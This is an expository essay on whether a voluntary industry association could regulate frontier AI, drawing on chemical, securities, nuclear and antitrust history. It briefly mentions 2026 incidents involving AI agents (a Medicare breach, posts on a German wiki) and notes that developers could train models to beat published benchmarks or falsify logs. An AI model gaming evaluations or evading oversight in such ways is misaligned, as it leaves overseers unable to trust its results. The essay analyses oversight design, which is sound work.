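The American chemical industry has tried regulating itself through an association without real penalties, on a scale large enough to measure the results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

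The association's codes covered more than 100 management practices, including pollution control and emergency planning, but each company set its own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

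King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

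The companies that joined Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation program, were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. This is consistent with badly run companies joining for cover, since membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell them from better-run members. After 1990 the non-members cut their emissions faster than before, but the members did not. In the simpler analyses, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They also warned that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. Still, they found no sign that membership helped companies improve faster.

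A later analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, separated the effect of membership from the kind of company that chooses to join by looking at each company's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join the programme but would not directly change emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members did not reduce pollution relative to comparable non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher, enough to offset about a year of the normal decline.

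Two studies using different methods reached much the same conclusion, so the finding is fairly solid for this programme before 2002, when the association began to require outside certification. It applies less directly to associations backed by an agency. Peer pressure worked better in the nuclear industry, but the utilities there had the NRC to fear.

The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied, but their comparison of members with non-members showed that the industry association deserved little credit. Without that comparison, the association could have claimed the fall as its own success. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, too few for such a comparison. If its members' models became safer, an association could take the credit and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

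### Promises under inspection

Companies sometimes keep promises to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examines when such promises led to better compliance at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had made the promise under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

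Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records, the ones a regulator most wants to reform, were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats seems to conflict with the idea that a government backstop makes self-regulation work. The two may be compatible if the backstop means regularly inspecting every company, rather than threatening one company to make it sign an agreement. If so, the government took the wrong approach to AI developers in 2026. Officials restricted or pressed individual companies in the summer and collected signatures in September, but nobody has begun regular inspections. The finding comes from industrial plants, though, and a few very large AI companies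 may respond to threats differently from thousands of plants.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

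The average score was 53.3 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and a few commitments made little sense for companies that barely develop models. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers, working separately, disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. That vagueness is a fault in the commitments, since nobody can punish a company for breaking a promise whose meaning is unclear. The White House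 also created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 for the rest. The Forum may have helped by publishing advice on carrying out such commitments, but its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety reports, and they had all signed up in the first round. The scores measure disclosure, so they can't show whether the members behave better. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises against their emissions, but no comparable public measure exists for AI.

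Events since then suggest that a company's conduct can differ from what it discloses. OpenAI, the top scorer, had promised in 2023 to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Yet in 2026 it was slow to disclose both the Medicare breach and its agents' posts on the German wiki. The 2023 promise was worded so vaguely that it is debatable whether it covered either event.

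Five of the six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 had also signed the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, fit the companies that sign them and let the public check the results. The December 2026 deadlines partly meet the first recommendation, but they don't require anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

### How FINRA missed Madoff and Stanford

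A regulator with strong powers and regular inspections can still miss very large frauds. In December 2008 the financier Bernard Madoff admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford, who sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, of a fraud worth billions of dollars. Both men controlled brokerage firms that belonged to FINRA.

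FINRA's board set up a special committee in April 2009 to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's lawyers read the examination files from 2003 to 2009 and held 60 interviews with FINRA staff, according to FINRA's report of the review.

FINRA told senators in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that it or its predecessor had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for two decades. From 1997 it also examined the firm's trading every year. The regular examinations usually covered finances, internal controls, money-laundering checks and emergency plans. But Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority.

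An informant alleged to FINRA that Stanford was selling to unsophisticated investors in Latin America and that his bank's assets were "well below" what it owed them. FINRA did not follow this up, according to Stanford International Victims Group's *Finra Missed Chances to Catch Stanford* (2009), which reproduces a news story about the review. Part of the difficulty was that it was unclear whether a foreign bank's certificates legally counted as securities.

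The committee wanted FINRA to have wider jurisdiction and to make fraud detection central to its examinations. It also wanted an end to "near-total reliance on data provided by member firms", as Investment Executive summarised it. (The SEC missed Madoff as well, despite detailed tips from an analyst at a rival firm, so replacing the association with an agency would not have been a cure.)

An AI association could repeat both mistakes. If it could regulate only models on sale, it would examine the public product while an internal research team did the risky work, much as FINRA examined the brokerage. And if it relied on the developer's own logs and test scores, a dishonest developer could falsify them. Financial inspectors can ask a bank or a securities depository whether the assets exist. The nearest equivalent for AI is the company that provides the computing power, whose records could show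 that a training run was larger, or a model more heavily used, than the developer reported. This check would be weakest for Google, which owns its data centres.

### When a member can walk away

FINRA's most severe penalty is expulsion, which works because brokers must be members to do business. A developer expelled from a voluntary association could keep selling its models to the same customers. It would also stop paying fees, and it would no longer admit inspectors, so the association would know less about a company it had good reason to worry about.

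Expelling a developer would hurt the association more than the developer. The Standards Authority expects to start with three members, so it would lose a third of its membership and perhaps a larger share of its budget. The other two members would then follow rules that a direct competitor ignored. Members would know this when they voted on expulsion. A developer that expected punishment could also resign first or, like Sumitomo Metals, stop cooperating and negotiate its return.

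An AI association could discourage members from leaving. FINRA can bring charges against a firm for two years after it resigns, and the association could write a similar term into its membership contract. The contract could also require several months' notice, so that no company could quit in the week before a launch. Outside pressure would matter more. If federal agencies bought only from companies that followed the rules, as Thomas suggests for an interim body, or if insurers charged non-members more, expulsion would cost a company money, though perhaps less than $500 million.

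Legislation could follow Japan's crypto law by making companies that leave the association answer to the agency under equivalent rules. The agency would then supervise any developer the association expelled. This seems a sensible minimum for any voluntary association meant to last, though the agency would need to be capable of taking over supervision.

### Developers and models outside the membership

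Some of the most important developers would never be members, so Thomas's plan for foreign models puts the duties on American cloud hosts, resellers of model access, and companies that put the models to use.

The deterrence condition looks much easier to meet for a deployer than for a developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital saves $200,000 a year by running an unregistered model and has a 10 percent chance of being caught. A fine of just over $2 million would make the violation unprofitable on average, and regulators routinely impose fines of that size. A foreign developer outside the reach of American courts might ignore the rule, but its American customers have lawyers and assets to lose.

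Cloud companies would be the main means of detecting violations. Ansari describes proposals for computing providers to verify who their customers are, keep records and cut off those who break the rules, as banks do under anti-money-laundering laws. This is easiest for training, where a few large customers rent thousands of chips for months. Everyday use is harder to monitor because it consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Checking them would mean reading what customers ask, which raises privacy problems that recording the size of a training run does not.

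Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use models and found that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. These methods work best when the deployer cooperates. A dishonest deployer could lie about which model it was running, and a user can retrain a downloadable model to remove its built-in safeguards. Controls on the cloud platform can survive this retraining because they sit outside the model, so a rule that binds the cloud host is more useful than a promise from the developer.

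Hosts would have a motive to enforce such a rule too eagerly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and compete with the foreign developers whose models they would check. Thomas's register of open-weight models would leave the decision to the supervisor, and whoever submitted a failed model could have it retested after changes, at their own expense. This is fairer than letting the hosts decide, but the tests would have to keep up with new releases, or businesses would be stuck with old models while less scrupulous users had the latest ones.

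Private copies of downloaded models would remain out of reach, and Ansari judged none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

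## Capture by the regulated companies

An association is captured when its members have influenced it to serve their interests. It may then prefer not to find violations, in which case its inspections and fines deter nobody. People use the word "capture" loosely, often for any regulator whose decision they dislike, and an AI association with developers on its board would be accused of it from its first day.

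### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought companies usually want the state to protect them from new rivals, because newcomers would soon share any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since 1938. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

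Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), consider this far too easy a test, since almost any rule benefits someone. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In their view, anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The evidence should also show that the industry acted to bring about this shift, and that its efforts were effective enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

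An AI association might drop a biology test because a developer says it gives unreliable results, which saves the developer a month. If the test was unreliable, the association has relied on honest expertise and the public has lost nothing. If the developer knew that the test worked and sent misleading data, the association has been fooled, and if this keeps happening the association is captured. A developer that argues openly for a shorter test is only lobbying. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart for years.

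Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases of capture. Scholars can accept those misses, but the designer of an AI association has to block the likely routes to capture without waiting for proof. The test also needs a measure of the public interest, and Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can provide one. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so anyone who claimed that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had been captured would first have to argue for a view of its purpose.

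Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator, from weak capture, where the rules are still worth having. They suspect that weak capture is common. An AI association would probably have some weak capture, though how much is uncertain. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss find that recent complaints are mostly about companies weakening rules, which they call corrosive capture. Both could happen in AI, since large developers might welcome tests that a start-up can't afford, and every developer would like shorter tests.

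### How companies gain influence

The most visible route to capture is the board. If FINRA's 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two of its 12 public governors for a majority. Committees may matter more, because they decide what the board votes on.

Companies could also capture an association through its funding. The specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison only partly fits a compulsory association, because a bond issuer that disliked a rating could try another agency, while a developer would have no other association to join. The developer could still press for a small budget. The comparison better fits the external auditors in the White House accord, since each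 company will choose its own.

Staff can favor member companies because they used to work for one or hope to. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice-president of a regulated company. They treat this only as grounds for suspicion. The temptation would be stronger in AI, where a developer can offer an inspector several times a public salary.

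Capture through shared beliefs is harder to see. Regulators who spend their days with people from an industry can adopt their beliefs without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. At an AI association, the belief might be that any delay gives China the lead, and it might be true. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the companies had spread the belief on purpose, for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

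Finally, companies can control what the supervisor sees. The state supervisor would learn about an AI model mostly from the association, which would learn about it mostly from the developer, and either could leave out something awkward. Japan's nuclear regulator had this problem even without an association in between.

### The power companies and Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, which called the accident man-made in its July 2012 report. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as regulatory capture.

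The power companies lobbied through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The federation was not a regulator, but officials consulted it before they changed the rules. The commission found that the companies used it to avoid, weaken or delay safety measures. They wanted precautions against severe accidents to stay voluntary, and they resisted applying new standards to old reactors. They worried that stricter rules would force reactors to shut down and would help the residents who were suing them.

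The parliamentary commission's most damaging example concerned the loss of all electric power, which lasted for days at Fukushima in 2011. In the early 1990s the government's Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should have to withstand a long blackout. It told the companies that they did not need to plan for one, then asked them to write the explanation for that decision. The safety agency ignored several requests for evidence of this, and the parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

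The agency also learned some things very late. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant was designed for about six, but it didn't give the agency that figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. Ignorance only partly explains the agency's inaction. According to the commission, the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the plant's ground level could cut off all power, and it never ordered TEPCO to do anything about it.

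Many Japanese blamed *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), the practice by which retired officials take jobs in the industries they used to oversee. The economy ministry, which included the safety agency, counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over fifty years. Toru Ishida, who had run the ministry's energy agency, left in August 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO the following January. He resigned soon after the accident.

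It is hard to say how much difference amakudari made. Sixty-eight people took such jobs in fifty years, or fewer than three every two years across a dozen companies, though even a few could lead serving officials to hope for one. The agency's position probably mattered more, because it sat inside a ministry whose job included promoting nuclear power and its staff knew less about reactors than the companies did.

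The case easily meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, and the federation's lobbying shows intent. It is less clear that the lobbying caused the ministry's leniency, since a ministry that wanted more nuclear power might have been lenient anyway. Thomas would put his AI supervisor in the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so the supervisor could have the same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

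### The NASD and the missing eighths

In the 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, regulated American brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. Customers paid the difference, called the spread. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but dealers quoted many shares only in quarters, so a share might be offered at $20¼ or $20½ but never at $20⅜.

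A pricing convention among Nasdaq dealers kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth of a dollar. The SEC's 1996 report found that about 78 percent of domestic stocks priced above $10 in Nasdaq's main tier traded this way. Dealers who narrowed the gap got phone calls complaining about it, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. According to the report's appendix, senior traders taught juniors that the convention was the "professional" way to trade.

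The NASD knew about the convention by June 27, 1990, when its Trading Committee discussed it and one member called it an "ethic". The committee left the matter to a trade association of New York traders, who had little reason to change it. In June 1992 a senior executive sent top management a memo that described the peer pressure and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not open an investigation. When *Forbes* reported the phone calls a year later, the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

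In May 1994 the press reported that two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, had noticed the missing eighths in Nasdaq's price data and suspected collusion. The NASD denied it and paid for research to discredit them. (One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication of his results for $1,000.)

The dealers' power came largely from committees. Market makers, the firms that quoted the prices, filled most of the seats on the Trading Committee, and committees of members had to authorise every disciplinary case, which gave the industry a veto. The results show in the NASD's enforcement record for the group of firms that included the largest brokers. It brought two cases against them in 1991 for refusing to trade at their quoted prices, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. In 1995, with the SEC investigating, it brought 13. Meanwhile, it had specially inspected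 small firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, a system the market makers hated, and had held up membership applications from firms likely to use it.

SEC staff listened to thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls. In August 1996 the agency censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD paid no fine but, according to the SEC's press release (1996), promised to spend $100 million over five years on enforcement. The Spokesman-Review reported that this money would come from fees on trades and brokers, and that the SEC had charged no individual officials. According to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*, an outside consultant approved by the SEC would check compliance for three years.

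The NASD gave its board a majority from outside the industry and moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the stock market. Members' committees lost their veto over cases, and professional hearing officers began running disciplinary hearings.

This is a clear case of capture. A statute defined the NASD's duty, the NASD neglected it to the dealers' advantage, and dealers sat on the committees that made the decisions. The Justice Department also sued two dozen firms, and according to the Federal Register's summary, its complaint treated the convention as an agreement to fix prices. But the department's investigators found no sign that all the dealers had met and agreed on it. A short safety test could likewise become normal practice among AI developers without any conspiracy, if proposing a longer one came to seem unprofessional.

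### What the safeguards can do

The NASD's reforms are the best evidence for putting a majority of independent members on an AI association's board, but they don't prove much. The SEC was writing rules that made dealers show customers' better offers to the whole market while the NASD reorganised itself, and it said that lasting improvement needed both. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of the new board from that of the new rules.

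FINRA has kept its public majority but still has critics. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has long accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Rule 4111, on high-risk brokers, is a more specific test. FINRA restricted no firm under the rule in its first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms in securities disputes, and a regulator may reasonably start slowly with a new power, but zero is still strikingly low.

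The Council on Foreign Relations specialists raise the problem of "composition drift", in which public governors pick up conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them. Thomas proposes a safeguard that could make this worse, requiring most of the industry governors as well as most of the independent ones to approve each new independent governor. He wants governors whom the industry respects, which is sensible, but this rule gives developers a veto over the people who are supposed to outvote them. Letting the industry comment on candidates but not vote on them would be safer.

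Thomas would also have the developers elect their governors jointly instead of giving each company a seat. That would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurts its rivals, but it would do little to stop the companies from pursuing an interest they all share. The NASD's regional districts elected most of its governors, and dealers still dominated the association.

Thomas proposes a levy on computing to weaken any one developer's influence over the budget, but he cites no track record for it. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would go further, letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing safety specifications. This is a good division because a funder's influence would do the most harm in the specifications, which cost relatively little to write. Someone else would have to pay for them, though, and Thomas considers money from Congress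 unstable.

Japan's experience gives some support to cooling-off periods, which bar former staff from working for a company they regulated. In 2012 parliament replaced the nuclear safety agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry, and generally barred the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. The authority's independence from the ministry may have contributed more to that decision than the ban on returning did.

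A one-year cooling-off period is long enough for an AI engineer to miss a generation of models, so good engineers might refuse to work for the association unless it paid them through that year. At Thomas's benchmark, that could cost $1 million per departure. Thomas wants companies to lend engineers to help write rules, and these engineers would go straight back to their employers. A cooling-off period would therefore suit inspectors and governors better, and the association could treat the engineers on loan as advisers without a vote.

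Of these safeguards, publication has the strongest evidence. Christie and Schultz used price data to find what the NASD's own committee had discussed four years earlier but not disclosed. Publishing formal decisions would not have exposed the NASD's failure, which was that it never made one. An AI association would therefore also need to publish test results, cases it closed without action, and how each governor voted. Some test results would have to stay secret, because a detailed finding about a model's ability to design a pathogen is itself dangerous, but the association could still publish the votes.

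### Agencies, critics and the coalition letter

Defenders of an AI association reply, correctly, that government agencies get captured too. Stigler took many of his examples from government bodies, and the regulator captured at Fukushima was a government agency. ProPublica describes a milder American case at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the plant run past the date by which the agency's staff had wanted it inspected for cracks. Early in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, though the agency's chairman insisted that the decision had adequate technical grounds.

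An association nevertheless starts out closer to capture, because companies have seats and votes in it by right, whereas they have to persuade an agency's officials. Supervision helps compensate for this, because the companies have to win over the supervisor as well. The SEC eventually investigated and censured the NASD, while no one did the same to Japan's nuclear agency before the tsunami. But the SEC acted only after outsiders had published the evidence, and it acknowledged that it too was responsible for overseeing the market. Its investigation succeeded because it could demand the tapes.

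Many critics do not want to risk capture. On September 16, the day after OpenAI confirmed its work on an industry standards body, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked senators to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. They mainly cited the summer's incidents with AI agents, and said the companies had not been fully open about them.

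The planned Standards Authority would clearly fail their test. Thomas's association might pass or fail depending on how one reads "set", because developers' engineers would help draft the rules and a government supervisor would approve them or write its own. The signatories don't explain how they would stop companies from capturing the government agency instead, though their request that states keep the right to pass stricter laws would help. Carpenter and Moss cite federal banking agencies' overriding of state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s as an example of how regulation can be gradually weakened. If states keep their powers, a developer that has won over the federal government still has to comply with the laws of states such as California.

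### A rulebook only the companies have seen

The federal testing framework of August 2026 is a useful test case for these ideas because the government runs it directly and the companies agreed to it in private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from press reports and people familiar with the process. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

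People with very different views of regulation objected to the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that if only tech companies know what is in the rulebook, "it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, one that people could question.

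By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence doesn't show capture. The big companies had access, and they may gain if customers prefer models that the government has approved. But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that exclusion could spare smaller developers a month's delay just as easily as it could drive away their customers. The large developers also seem to have accepted a burden that a captured regulator would be unlikely to start with. During the review, the government would hold the model in a secure environment and, according to Axios, limit the company's own employees' access to it.

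Nobody has shown that the companies asked for the secrecy. The president's June order already allowed officials to classify the benchmarks that decide which models count, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of that decision. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train its model to beat a published hacking benchmark. That doesn't justify hiding the definitions, the length of the review or the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to the models. Outsiders would need at least that information, and a record of what each company asked officials to change, to tell whether the largest developers had shaped the framework in their favour.

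## Safety cooperation and competition law

A captured association may shield its members from competition, but some safety rules can work only by restricting competition. If five developers agree to test every model for three extra months, none of them loses customers to a rival that skips the tests. But during those months customers go without the better models and may pay more for the old ones. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists largely to prevent agreements that have this effect.

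The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It covers agreements to limit output as well as agreements to fix prices, because companies that jointly sell less can charge more. A developer can legally decide alone to delay a model, but if it agrees with its rivals to do so, prosecutors may bring charges and customers can sue for three times their losses. If an agreed delay cost customers a hypothetical $1 billion, the developers could owe $3 billion, so their lawyers might advise against even a sincere safety agreement.

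American judges do not accept the defence that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978. Judges are more tolerant of technical standards, and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. AI companies could therefore probably agree on a shared test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but probably not on a shared calendar of release dates.

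A government can legally order the same delay. A developer that obeys the order hasn't made an agreement with its rivals, and Congress, which wrote the Sherman Act, can decide that safety justifies slower progress. If developers made that decision themselves, customers harmed by the delay couldn't vote them out.

### The Japanese oil cartel

Japanese ministries preferred to ask companies to limit output together, an arrangement between a private agreement and a government order. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (Yoshikawa, 1983) describes an early case from 1952, when MITI, the trade and industry ministry, recommended that cotton mills hold production to 150,000 bales a month. It gave each mill a maximum and threatened to cut the raw cotton imports of any mill that refused. Parliament also passed special statutes that exempted cartels from the Antimonopoly Law, Japan's competition statute.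 Companies formed 19,762 cartels under these statutes between 1953 and March 1982, mostly with a ministry's approval. They formed 265 under the Antimonopoly Law's own exemptions, which required approval from Japan's Fair Trade Commission.

The oil companies had no exemption for what they did in 1973. Twelve suppliers raised their prices together several times that year, and the Japan Petroleum Association told 14 refiners how much oil each could process. The commission told them to stop, but they formed new cartels. By then oil prices were soaring, and detergent and toilet paper had disappeared from supermarkets. In 1974 the commission asked prosecutors to charge the twelve companies and the association. According to Yoshikawa, the commission had never before sought criminal punishment for a cartel, and its chairman, Toshihide Takahashi, wanted businesses to learn that a cartel was a crime.

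The defendants argued that they had followed guidance MITI gave under a 1962 statute on the oil business. On September 26, 1980, the Tokyo High Court ruled that a ministry may guide each company separately but may not invite companies to act together. It convicted the twelve companies and their executives of fixing prices, fined the companies ¥1.5 million to ¥2.5 million, and gave the executives suspended sentences of four to ten months. The court also found the association's production limits illegal, but acquitted the association because it had good reason to believe they were legal. Other associations could hardly use that defense afterward, because the judgment had made the legal limit clear.

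Japan's Supreme Court upheld most of the price-fixing convictions on February 24, 1984. It also accepted that officials may give guidance on prices without a specific statutory power if circumstances call for it, their methods are socially acceptable, and the guidance does not conflict with the basic purpose of the Antimonopoly Law. A company that merely complies with such guidance does not act illegally. The oil companies, however, had agreed among themselves how far to raise prices once MITI approved, which the guidance had not asked them to do.

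Guidance was therefore a defence for companies that obeyed officials, but not for companies that made a deal and then had officials approve it. A Japanese AI developer would probably have this defence if a ministry told it, separately from its rivals, to test for another month, but would not have it if the developers agreed on the extra month together and then took the plan to the ministry. Matsushita (1996), in *The Intersection of Industrial Policy and Competition*, writes that after the oil decisions MITI had to avoid using cartels to carry out its policies.

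Japanese consumers who sued oil companies over a cartel recovered almost nothing. Multinational Monitor's *Japanese Consumers Lose Suit Against Oil Companies, But Set Important Precedent* (1981) reports on three lawsuits by consumer groups. In two, the judges accepted that the companies had formed a cartel but awarded no damages, because the oil-exporting countries might have caused the price rise. One group of 343 Tokyo consumers settled for part of its legal fees and a donation to a legal aid organisation. Customers of AI companies would have at least as much trouble proving their losses from a delayed model.

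Orders to stop came too late, since a cartel could raise prices, dissolve when the commission noticed, and keep the money. In 1977 parliament added a surcharge on a cartel's sales, set at 2 percent for manufacturers. An illegal AI pause of a few months would pose the same problem, because it could end before any authority finished investigating.

### When supervision is real

American courts took a similar view of informal official approval much earlier. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and some federal officials knew about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that these buying programs had no antitrust immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them".

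Competition law gives more leeway to industry bodies that American states set up to regulate. A state may replace competition with regulation, but if it leaves the regulating to people in the industry, it must state a clear policy and actively supervise them. A case involving North Carolina's dental board tested this requirement. Six of its eight members were practising dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists did, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the cheaper services left the market.

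The FTC challenged North Carolina's dental board, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board. Its status as a state agency did not protect it, because people who competed in the market controlled it and the state did not supervise them. The justices said that a supervisor must actually review decisions, not just have the authority to do so. The review must cover substance as well as procedure, and the supervisor must have the power to veto or change a decision and must not compete in the market.

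That ruling governs bodies that states create, so it would apply directly to an AI association set up by California. For federally supervised bodies, courts have asked whether the agency had power over the conduct and was using it. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Dallas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to him without explaining why. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court refused to let investors challenge the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had power over them and had been using it.

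Thomas's design would probably pass, because the supervisor approves every rule and can write rules itself. The private nondelegation doctrine requires much the same powers, so one set of controls would solve both legal problems. The White House task force that follows the September accord holds meetings and sets dates, but it does not review agreements among the companies and has no power to change them.

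### Exemptions open to AI developers

Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the statute that creates the association. Congress has passed milder protections before. In 1984 it told judges to weigh the benefits of joint research projects, and it limited damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. In 2004 it extended this treatment to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could use the 2004 protection, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be open to lawsuits over what they agreed there.

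An exemption can lead to collusion beyond what it allows. Japan's competition commission used to license "depression cartels" for industries whose prices had fallen below their average costs, usually for only four to six months. Matsushita reports the criticism that companies got used to negotiating output with their competitors and went on colluding in other areas after the licence ended. Developers who met to plan a pause would learn one another's release dates and perhaps their prices, which could also help them collude later. An exemption could reduce this danger by requiring each company to give its plans to the association's staff, who would not pass them on.

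The quicker route is a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out. The president or a delegate must first find a threat to national defence or preparedness. The Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do, and the government publishes the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An AI agreement about cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit the Act's purpose fairly easily, but a general slowdown would be harder to fit. The agreement would not bind developers that declined to sign, or competition authorities in Europe or Asia.

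### Could an association coordinate a slowdown?

Safety cooperation between competing AI companies became a practical question in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, according to The Straits Times. Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would slow down, Stan reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the warnings behind these appeals "irresponsible" and said they had no scientific basis.

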